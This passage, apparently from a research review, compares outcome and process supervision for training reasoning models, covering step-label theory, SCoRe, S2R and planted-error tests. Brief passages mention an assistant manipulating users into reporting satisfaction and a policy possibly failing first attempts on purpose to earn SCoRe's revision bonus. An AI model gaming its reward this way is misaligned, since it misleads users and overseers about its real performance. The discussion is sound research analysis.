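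Emadi concludes that step-level supervision becomes necessary beyond the limit. This follows if the aim is to judge whether early steps are valid, as with a proof that people will read line by line, but not if the aim is only to get more right answers. In the example with a million results and η = 0.9, changing a step beyond the 110-step limit from good to bad alters the chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points. The effect shrinks with each earlier step, so all the steps beyond the limit together could change that chance by only about one percentage point. This small effect is the main reason an outcome reward misses those steps.

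The bound also applies only to a learner that relies on final results, whereas a reward model can read the steps in between. In the two-state model, a learner that could tell from the text whether a chain was on track could count how often chains go wrong and how often they recover. It would need final results only to learn which state leads to a right answer. The proof by Jia and colleagues uses intermediate positions in a similar way. Emadi argues that their theorem doesn't apply to deep chains because C grows exponentially with length. The underlying difficulty is the same, since both results depend on whether a learner can recognise that two different texts have reached the same position.

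There is little evidence that real training runs into this limit. The main tests of signal decay used artificial chains with ten states. The formula fits these almost perfectly, but the tests don't show how fast the signal fades in a language model's trace. Emadi also attributes the poor value networks in *VinePPO* to signal decay, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that those networks' errors grew towards the end of a trace, where final results should carry the most information.

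According to Emadi, extra attempts at a question help less than their number suggests. If the results of W attempts have a correlation of ρ, they give only as much information as W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent attempts. On GSM8K the correlation was about 0.49, so even a very large group gives only as much information as about two independent attempts. Much of this correlation presumably arises because some questions are easier than others, and GRPO removes that shared part by subtracting the group's average. Continuations that a model draws independently from one fixed text have no correlation once the text is given. The limit of about two therefore affects estimates of average success across questions more than it affects comparisons between choices on one question.

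The same theory suggests that process supervision could work with fewer checks than one per step. A check partway through a trace acts as a final result for the steps before it, so what matters is how far each step is from the next check. If the signal fades at a constant rate, even spacing is best. With a limit of 32 steps, a 100-step trace needs at least three intermediate checks, rather than 100. A trainer could, for instance, check intermediate results at a few milestones.

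### A smaller advantage for step labels

*The Deterministic Horizon* gives a more modest estimate of the value of step labels. It considers how many examples are needed to learn a verifier, which judges whether a trace reaches the right answer. The training traces have either a label for every step or one label at the end. For traces of n steps, the thesis claims that outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, or about 6.7 times as many at 20 steps and 21.7 times at 100.

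Rewards for single steps might assign credit better when models have the same overall success rate but each is weak at a different step. Step labels show where each model is weak, whereas final results look the same for all of them. This advantage requires that models can give the same answers through different reasoning, so it disappears if the answers already reveal everything about the steps.

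The bounds in the theorem don't by themselves imply the ratio. For T examples, n steps and a constant d for the complexity of the problem, the thesis gives an upper bound of d · n · ln(T/n)/T on the error with step labels and a lower bound of d · n · ln(T)/T on the error with outcome labels. These bounds differ only in the logarithm. For a million examples and 20 steps, the second is 28% larger than the first, far less than a factor of 6.7.

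Experiments give the formula some support. Traces on MATH averaged 14.3 steps, so the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after an allowance for wrong labels. The measured ratio was 4.8 ± 0.3. This is good evidence that step labels make training a verifier more efficient in that setting. But one ratio at one average length cannot show that the advantage grows as n/ln n, and the figure of 6.7 at 20 steps remains a prediction. The thesis also extends the ratio to reinforcement learning, but it treats rewards for steps as equivalent to labels for steps, without a separate proof.

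The three results look contradictory mainly because all of them compare "outcome" with "process" supervision. They ask for different things:

| Source | What the learner has to produce | Extra cost of outcome labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy, from a fixed set of traces | Polynomial in length, for the same coverage |
| Emadi | A verdict on one early step, from final results alone | Exponential in the distance to the end |
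| *The Deterministic Horizon* | A verifier for whole traces | About n/ln n, if the claim holds |

Even if the ratio in the last row is exact, it doesn't contradict the first row. *The Deterministic Horizon* notes that n/ln n is smaller than a polynomial factor. The bound by Jia and colleagues allows the number of traces to grow with the cube of the length, which at 20 steps is a factor of 8,000, far more than 6.7. A factor of 6.7 would still matter a great deal to a trainer buying labels, and the theorem can't be used to predict it.

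### The first comparison, in 2022

Experiments began before these theorems existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which human annotators found a wrong step. For example, one solution contains the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct answer, 12.

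Their form of reinforcement learning was expert iteration. The model writes many solutions, the trainer keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Bad solutions simply drop out, so training never pushes against them directly as GRPO does. Uesato and colleagues compared three ways to choose what to keep:

- With a checker, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and the trainer kept solutions with the right final answer.
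- With an ORM, the trainer kept the solution with the highest score out of 96.
- With a PRM, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the trainer kept the best one, and the model continued from there.

Some runs began with a model given only five worked examples in its prompt. Others began with SFT on human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision because those solutions show every step. At test time, the system again wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

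| Training | Choice at test time | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, then checker | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| SFT only | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Prompt, then checker | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Prompt, then ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| SFT, then ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| SFT, then PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows compare outcome and process supervision most directly. Their final-answer errors are almost equal, although the checker needed only a few tokens of human input per problem and the worked solutions took hundreds. The trace errors differ much more, but they are uncertain. The first row's trace error is 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators mark it wrong, and 31.7% if one annotator is enough. For SFT, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

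The systems in the third and fourth rows both used an ORM to choose the final solution, and all their training labels came from final answers. Yet training with the ORM left a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% with the checker. The ORM seems to have learned more than its labels contained. Its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a network to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer and compare.

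This is some evidence that a learned reward model can correct reasoning, but stricter selection may explain part of the improvement. In the runs that began with a prompt, the checker kept every solution with a right answer, while the ORM kept only the best of 96. The ranges also overlap, at 2.1% to 22.8% for the checker and 2.6% to 8.4% for the ORM.

Rewards for single steps brought no further gain, as the last two rows are equal within the uncertainty. When each model wrote just one solution, taking the most probable token each time, the policy trained with the ORM was better, with a final-answer error of 31.2% against 34.4%. Both methods generated about the same amount of text per problem, since 96 candidates for every step add up to roughly 96 solutions. But the PRM, which started from the trained ORM, learned from only 1,560 annotated solutions, whereas the ORM learned from 96 solutions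 to each of about 7,000 training problems. A PRM with more labels might have done better.

Uesato and colleagues also warn that outcome supervision is better suited to mathematics than to other tasks. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers tends to reward correct steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

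### More labels and harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that the current PRM had scored highly despite a wrong answer, because labeling obvious errors would have improved the PRM little.

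The generator and both reward models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The PRM's choice was right 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

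These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the PRM had mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with much smaller models, which all learned from the same solutions. The large PRM replaced the human annotators. One group of small models learned from the large PRM's label for each step, another from its label for the whole solution, and a third only from the result of checking the final answer.

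Step labels gave the best reward models at every amount of data. The large PRM's labels for whole solutions worked better than final-answer checks, because those checks accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The large PRM also produced the step labels, which Lightman and colleagues used only up to the first error. Step labels and whole-solution labels therefore carry the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong one, step labels also show where the first error is. That addition alone made the reward model noticeably better at ranking new solutions.

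But Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions. They deliberately did not train the generator by reinforcement learning, so their result, like the ratio in *The Deterministic Horizon*, is about learning a judge. It doesn't show that training with the better judge would produce a better policy, because a policy in training can drift towards solutions that the PRM overrates. Of the two founding studies, only the one by Uesato and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of reward model, and it found no clear difference.

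### Using the first error instead of scoring every step

If the valuable part of a step label is the location of the first error, a training method might use only that location. Several methods from 2026 build on this idea. RRPO and SRPO resample from a suspected faulty step. InT trains on interventions that the model itself proposes. VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, rewards the part of a trace before its first error. These three approaches need different kinds of judge and fail in different ways.

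Restarting from a step within a trace makes it easier to tell which steps affected the result. Suppose a trace has 100 steps and something seems wrong at step 60. If the model writes eight new continuations from the end of step 59, they all share the first 59 steps, so any difference in their scores must come from step 60 onwards. VinePPO makes the same kind of comparison at every step. For a ten-step trace, writing nine continuations from only the halfway point takes about a tenth as much text as writing nine from every step.

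The principle doesn't require a learned reward model, because a checker can score the new continuations. The trainer could choose which step to suspect by using a process reward model, the model's own uncertainty, or even random selection. If the suspicion is wrong, the trainer wastes some generated text but does not reward a mistake.

Another weakness of GRPO is that it can reinforce only what the model already writes. An intervention addresses this with a proposed correction that puts the missing step into the training text. Fine-tuning can then make that step more likely, however rare it was before. The model is its own judge, so this doesn't need a separate reward model either.

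To propose corrections to its own trace, a model must notice mistakes that it could not avoid. This is plausible where checking is easier than solving, especially if the model can compare its trace with a reference solution. But models don't always judge their own work reliably, as the overconfident policy in *DeepSeekMath-V2* showed. Testing whether traces that continue from a correction reach the right answer would catch some bad corrections, but it would require generating more text.

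Rewarding the correct part of a failed trace depends most heavily on a judge of steps, because a checker cannot locate the error. In the pump trace that misreads the question, the first three lines are correct and only the last subtracts where it should add, but GRPO would penalise all four. Training on many traces would offset the penalty on the correct lines, but rewarding them directly would reduce the noise. It would also provide a training signal when a whole group fails and GRPO learns nothing, since the traces may still differ in how far they got before the first error.

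The drawback is that the judge's mistakes go straight into the reward. If the judge places the first error one line too late, training makes that error more likely. Even with a perfect judge, the policy could earn credit for a long series of valid steps that do not help solve the problem. The result on advantages by Jia and colleagues does not apply here, because a reward for validity does not measure how a step changes the chance of success. Keeping the reward for a valid opening well below the reward for a right answer limits the damage.

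| Idea | Who or what judges the steps | Main extra cost | If the judge picks the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return and sample again | Anything that raises a suspicion | New continuations | Wasted text |
| Propose an intervention | The model itself | Critiques and corrections | The model may learn a bad correction |
| Reward the sound opening | A PRM or a model that writes critiques | Judging every failed trace | Training may reward the error |

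Because these methods use different amounts of compute per update, comparing them after the same number of training updates can be misleading. Eight continuations from the middle of a trace take as much text as four complete traces, so a method that adds them to a group of 16 should be compared with GRPO on groups of 20. The comparison should also count any text that a judge reads or writes. The choice of measure can change which method looks better, as it did for VinePPO, which had slower training rounds than PPO but needed far fewer of them.

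The restarting point also determines what the model is trained to do. Restarting just before the wrong conversion trains it to convert correctly, which lowers the error rate e, but doesn't train it to detect a wrong conversion that is already written. To raise the recovery rate r, at least some attempts would have to start after the mistake, with "1.5 hours is 150 minutes" left in the text.

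## Does training on outcomes teach a model to repair its errors or only to avoid them?

Suppose a model makes the conversion error in the pump problem half the time, corrects it in one case out of five, and makes no other mistakes. It gets 60% of its answers right. Training could raise that to 90% by cutting the error from one trace in two to one in eight, which lowers the error rate e. It could also reach 90% by leaving the error as common as before but raising the share corrected from one in five to four in five, which raises the recovery rate r. A checker would reward both changes equally. The difference would show only if someone wrote "1.5 hours is 150 minutes" into a trace and let the model continue. A model that had learned to avoid the error would recover 20% of the time, compared with 80% for one that had learned to repair it.

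### More reflection under a checker

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model that began to reflect on its work during outcome training. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with GRPO and a checker, without SFT. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces became much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the traces rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 training steps.

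Nobody rewarded these words directly. The most likely explanation is that traces containing them succeeded more often, so rechecking tended to earn a higher final score, as it did in the 80 attempts at the pump problem. But counting these words is a poor way to measure r, because longer traces tend to contain more of every word, and "wait" can introduce a repair, a needless check or a change for the worse. DeepSeek did not test the model on the same planted errors before and after training, so we can't tell from this run how much of the higher accuracy came from repairs.

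### Why imitating corrections failed

A few months before DeepSeek published its results, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train repair directly. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they gave a model two attempts at each problem. Between the attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version, using the same wording whether or not the solution was right.

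Without special training, revision lowered accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 263 of 500 MATH problems on the first attempt but only 207 on the second, because it corrected 23 wrong answers and made 79 right ones wrong.

The obvious remedy was SFT on examples of successful correction. Kumar and colleagues tried two methods. STaR kept the cases in which Gemini had itself turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT took a wrong solution and a right solution to the same problem from separate attempts and presented them as an error and its correction. The results, converted here from percentages into numbers of problems, were as follows:

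| Training | Right at first attempt | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| STaR | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 |
| STaR, plus examples that stay right | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 |
| Pair-SFT | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| Pair-SFT, plus examples that stay right | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |

Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a right answer being kept, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which both attempts were right prevented most of these changes, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the model corrected none after the same addition. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then changes little or nothing.

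Their other explanation is distribution shift. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's solutions but worse at correcting its own. Similarly, on programming tasks, Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The earlier method DAgger dealt with this problem by collecting corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches.

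If the mismatch is the problem, a trainer might plant errors that closely resemble the model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where developers randomly shift the camera view during training and teach the system to steer back into its lane. Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudokus. In a fifth of the training traces, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by a fixed line admitting a mistake and then the right step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

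Wu and colleagues tested the models by cutting traces off just after the first error and letting the models continue. Some errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on clean traces.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
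| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognizing an error didn't guarantee that the model would repair it either. In the last row, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures, it wrote the same wrong step again.

Unrealistic errors can't explain the gap in multiplication, because the error-planting program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of natural errors when given 10,000 tries at each. But it could not reproduce their context. If a program plants "1.5 hours is 150 minutes" in the trace of a model that would have converted correctly, the model can see the mistake as soon as it checks. When the error is natural, the model itself calculated 150, and it may well get 150 again if it repeats the calculation.

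Wu and colleagues think this helps explain why on-policy reinforcement learning has worked better, but they didn't run any reinforcement learning for comparison. Their models were also tiny by current standards. The method still raised Sudoku accuracy by roughly ten percentage points for two of the three models.

### Paying for improvement

Kumar and colleagues found that a model can still collapse when it trains on its own attempts, and so sees the errors it makes itself. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker and rewarded only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the policy soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, the policy gets the same reward for giving a right answer twice as for correcting a wrong one, so the reward does not favour learning to revise.

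Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), therefore has two stages. In stage one, the checker rewards the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. The policy can't earn more by answering better at first, so it has to learn to revise. In stage two, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

α · (r₂ − r₁)

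where r₁ and r₂ are the checker's scores for the two attempts, each 1 or 0, and α is a positive constant, preferably above 1. With α = 2, the rewards add up like this:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Rewards for the answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

This total is higher for a wrong answer followed by a corrected one than for two right answers, so a policy might increase its reward by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

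After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 300 of the 500 MATH problems on its first attempt. On its second, it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong, for a total of 322. Kumar and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 percentage points in self-correction, because revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. But 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, although the answers it still got wrong on the first attempt were probably harder to correct.

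SCoRe raised accuracy by 11.8 points over the original model's first attempts, a relevant baseline because users of that model could have skipped the revision. Better first answers accounted for 7.4 of those points. In mathematics, then, the policy mainly learned to avoid errors and to leave correct answers unchanged.

The results for programming are better evidence of repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, the 164 problems in HumanEval. After training, the model's first attempts were no better (52.4% right, compared with 53.7% before), but it repaired 25 wrong programs instead of 13 and broke 5 right ones instead of 8. The outcome reward did raise r here, though the numbers are small.

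With ordinary outcome training on single answers to MATH problems, Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini's first attempts were 61.8% accurate, slightly better than with SCoRe, but revision still lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The training had lowered e and made revision less harmful, but not useful. Removing stage one from SCoRe reduced the gain from revision to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6, but differences of about two points on 500 problems could be due to chance.

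SCoRe also prompts the model to revise once, at a fixed point, whereas in a long reasoning trace the model has to decide for itself when to review its work. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this within a single trace, alternating between solving the problem and judging the solution until they judge it correct.

Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 3,100 traces that end with a right solution. Some traces are right at the first try, and the rest begin with up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a verdict rejecting it. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to produce the verdicts and the final solution, but not the wrong solutions. They then used reinforcement learning with a checker that scored either the final answer alone or every solution and verdict. Both kinds of reward made the model turn more wrong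 answers into right ones and fewer right answers into wrong ones. So reward did improve repair here, after SFT on traces containing the model's own errors had taught it to attempt repairs.

Total accuracy is weaker evidence about repair. The model solved 51.0% of MATH problems before training, 81.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 84.4% after training on final answers. But the developers' instruction-tuned version of the same model, trained without this method, solved 83.2%.

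Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of checking an answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again and compared results, it accepted 91% of right answers but caught only 57% of wrong ones. When it judged the solution without solving the problem again, it accepted 83% of right answers and caught 68% of wrong ones. This fits the explanation that a model tends to repeat its errors when it redoes its own calculation.

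All these rewards came from checkers. A learned reward model could supply the two scores in SCoRe's bonus, but the bonus depends on the difference between them, and α would magnify any error in that difference.

### A maze in which wrong turns are unavoidable

Theory can separate repair from avoidance more cleanly than these experiments do. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) model reasoning as a search through a maze. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training with a checker.) The maze has a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K stages in a row, and each stage is two points joined by L parallel edges.

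The policy's only input is the last edge it took and the direction it traveled. This doesn't indicate where the target is, so the policy picks a branch at random and, on average, enters W − 1 wrong ones before the right one. Training can't lower this error rate and can only change how quickly the policy gets to the end of a branch and back.

Before training, the policy chooses at random among the edges at each point. SFT on shortest paths trains it to keep going forward with a probability approaching 1. But shortest paths never retreat, so the policy's choices on the way back remain random. Retreating through one stage takes two choices. At the far end of the stage, L of the L + 1 edges lead back, but at the near end only one does. With L = 5, the chance of making both choices correctly is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. After a wrong choice, the policy goes forward to the dead end again, as it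 was trained to do, and has to restart the retreat. It escapes only if it gets back through all K stages without a wrong choice.

Wei and Kim prove that this policy needs time of order WL^K to find the target, whereas a policy trained on outcomes needs time of order WK. For W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5, that is 375 against 9, ignoring constants. The constants make the gap wider. According to the recurrence in their proof, the imitator takes about 1,580 steps on average to get from a dead end back to the fork, while a policy that retreats directly takes 7. The whole search takes about 3,180 steps for the imitator and 36 for the policy that retreats directly. (Each further stage multiplies the imitator's time by roughly (L + 1)²/L, which is 7.2 for L = 5, so L^K is a close approximation only when L is large compared with K.)

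Outcome training teaches the policy to keep going forward when it is moving forward and to keep retreating once it has turned back. Early in training, however, the reward can discourage retreat in the middle of a branch, because a policy facing backwards there may have turned round by accident before reaching the end, and the target could still lie further along the branch. Once forward moves are reliable, a policy facing backwards has almost always come from a dead end, so the reward favours retreat. In a simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, this early phase was very brief, and the average search time fell to 900 steps.

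The proof relies on strong assumptions. The policy is a table of probabilities with no memory, and training uses the exact average over all possible traces instead of a noisy sample. Each adjustment also depends only on the sign of that average, so a weak signal changes the policy as much as a strong one.

The argument for outcome training depends most on its assumption about the reward. Every attempt continues until it reaches the target, so all attempts earn the full reward for success and differ only in the penalty for length. A checker that ignored length would score a search of 3,180 steps the same as one of 36. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to work as well as a penalty. Real training usually has such a limit, and a trace that reaches it before giving an answer earns nothing.

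Wei and Kim also prove that imitation works if it has the right examples. An untrained policy that imitates the traces of the outcome-trained policy also needs only time of order WK. Those traces include wrong branches and the retreats from them, which shortest paths leave out. Exposure to failures and retreats is therefore what matters, and reinforcement learning has the advantage of producing such traces without anyone having to write them.

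Memory would also remove most of the imitator's disadvantage. If software stops the policy from taking the same edge twice in the same direction, the imitator needs time of order WKL, which is 45 compared with 9 in the small example. A language model can read its earlier steps, so if it uses them, its disadvantage should be far smaller than the theorem suggests.

### A task in which avoidance wins

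In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a task in which a policy can learn to avoid errors entirely. The policy starts somewhere on one of two chains of n points each and has to find the end of that chain. It can step forward, step back or jump to the other chain, and it gets a reward of 1 for finishing at the right end, with no penalty for length.

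A jump to the wrong chain is an error, and a jump back repairs it. Because the two chains are interchangeable, the policy is as likely to jump back as it was to jump away, so r can't rise unless e rises too. Outcome training drives both towards zero, and the policy learns to step forward every time. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training finds this direct route, even though a policy could move back and forth along the right chain for a very long time before reaching its end and still earn nearly as much reward.

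The proof requires enough easy examples, in which the policy starts near the end of its chain. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the policy barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with n. On a long route, an untrained policy almost always jumps at some point and is then equally likely to finish at either end. The reward is then close to a coin toss, much as in the two-state model when r equals e. On a short route, the policy often arrives before it jumps, so the reward can reinforce stepping forward. Stepping forward is the same skill at every point of the chain, so it carries over to long routes.

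The theorem covers a very simple single-layer transformer that already slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations, with a reward based on the final answer and its format, and then tested it on problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
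| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on problems easier than the test worked far better than training on problems exactly like it, though very easy problems alone were not enough. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the unknown and then calculated forward along it. The model had learned a reliable procedure, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that it had learned to repair errors.

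Together, the two theorems suggest that outcome training removes errors the policy can avoid, and teaches it to retreat from errors it can't avoid when delay would reduce the reward. SCoRe fits this pattern. Training on single answers improved the first attempt, and Kumar and co-authors had to hold first attempts fixed in stage one to make revision worth learning. Long proofs and large programs presumably involve both kinds of error, since even a good solver can't always tell in advance which approach will work.

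### Errors planted in finished models

Tests that plant errors in a trace measure recovery directly, and models can do well in them without having trained on long reasoning traces. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or a multiplication to a division, and the original model continued as though it had written the error itself. For five of the models, the percentages of right answers were:

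| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH, no error | MATH, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Llama and Qwen recovered from errors in a large share of cases, sometimes with phrases like "Wait a minute" that people associate with reasoning models. Silver and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies an existing ability. This is consistent with how credit assignment works, since the reward can't strengthen rechecking if the policy never rechecks.

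The amplification could still be large, since DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7 points on GSM8K while Llama lost 53. But DeepSeek-R1 is about nine times the size of the largest ordinary model in the test. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a fairer comparison because it is the same size and comes from the same base model, but Silver and colleagues could not find a provider that let them insert text into its answers. QwQ is smaller than Llama and still recovered more often on GSM8K, which suggests that size doesn't fully explain the difference.

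QwQ's ability to correct errors depended heavily on the style of the preceding text. When it had to continue from another model's opening that contained an error, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. In the same test, Llama scored 46.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0%. QwQ seems to start checking itself only when the text resembles its own.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a much larger test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted the traces of nine open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at five points from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through. They tried seven disturbances, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph and a paraphrase of everything so far. Each model then wrote eight continuations.

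The models mostly recovered from all seven. Larger models did better, and early disturbances did more damage. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the tests show recovery only on problems that were fairly easy for them. Their main measure also counts a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations are right. A model whose continuations each succeed 80% of the time would pass this test for 94% of problems, so a model can score nearly perfectly and still fail to recover in many continuations. Since another program or model wrote the disturbances, the models may also have caught them more easily than they would catch their own errors, as the tiny models of Wu and co-authors did.

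Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions could also make traces more than 200% longer. Paraphrasing instead shortened the trace but lowered accuracy, even though it kept the content. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then expressed less doubt themselves. Von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that such phrases are central to recovery. This is better evidence than counting how often models write "wait" because it comes from changing the text, though a paraphrase also changes other features of style.

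Some of the nine models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces by SFT, with no reinforcement learning in that step. They generally recovered too, as Wei and Kim's result on imitating the trained policy would predict. A model can evidently learn to recover by copying traces from a model trained on outcomes, without being trained on outcomes itself.

The same study tests how well two versions of Qwen3-30B, one built to reason at length and one not, can locate the first wrong step in a given solution. The reasoning version found the error in 50.8% of solutions to a word-sorting task, compared with 2.8% for the other, and in 76.8% of solutions to logic puzzles, compared with 57.2%. In multi-step arithmetic, the two were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%. The two versions are the same size, but they differ in more than their rewards. The uneven gains suggest that the ability to find errors improves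 much more for some kinds of task than for others.

### Checking an answer already reached

Tests with planted errors show what a model can do after something has gone wrong, but in ordinary use, much of the visible reflection changes nothing. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark each point where a trace reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

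More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where an error was more likely.

These shares underestimate the ability to repair. If most first answers are right, most checks should confirm them, however good the model is at catching errors. The recovery rate measures how often the model corrects a wrong first answer, and it can be respectable even when total accuracy rises only a little. For instance, if 20% of first answers were wrong, a net gain of 3 points would mean the model had repaired at least 15% of them.

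The method also ignores everything that happens before the first answer. The pump trace, in which the model rejects its own conversion and then reaches 1,320, would count as right on the first try, with no repair. Most repairs inside a chain of reasoning, which r describes, happen before the first answer and so are not counted.

Kang and colleagues also examined what models learn from reflective traces. They took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times and made six datasets for supervised fine-tuning, cutting the traces off after the first answer in one dataset, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each dataset had 28 million tokens. Two models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 points more accurate on average than the same models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and changes after the first answer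 for only 0.3.

Examples full of rechecking therefore improved how the models reached a first answer far more than how they corrected it afterward. Kang and colleagues suggest that such examples show several ways of solving the same problem, which would lower e. The models may also have learned to catch errors before they commit to an answer, which would raise r. Distinguishing these explanations would require planting errors before the first answer and comparing how often the two groups of models recover.

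## Are there many wrong paths and one right one, and what does training do to each?

Kang and colleagues suspected that traces full of rechecking help a model partly because they show several ways to solve one problem. That doesn't fit the idea that there are many wrong paths and only one right one, which is more plausible for final answers than for derivations. Researchers can check the idea for answers without any training by having a model solve the same problem many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

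### When a vote finds the right answer

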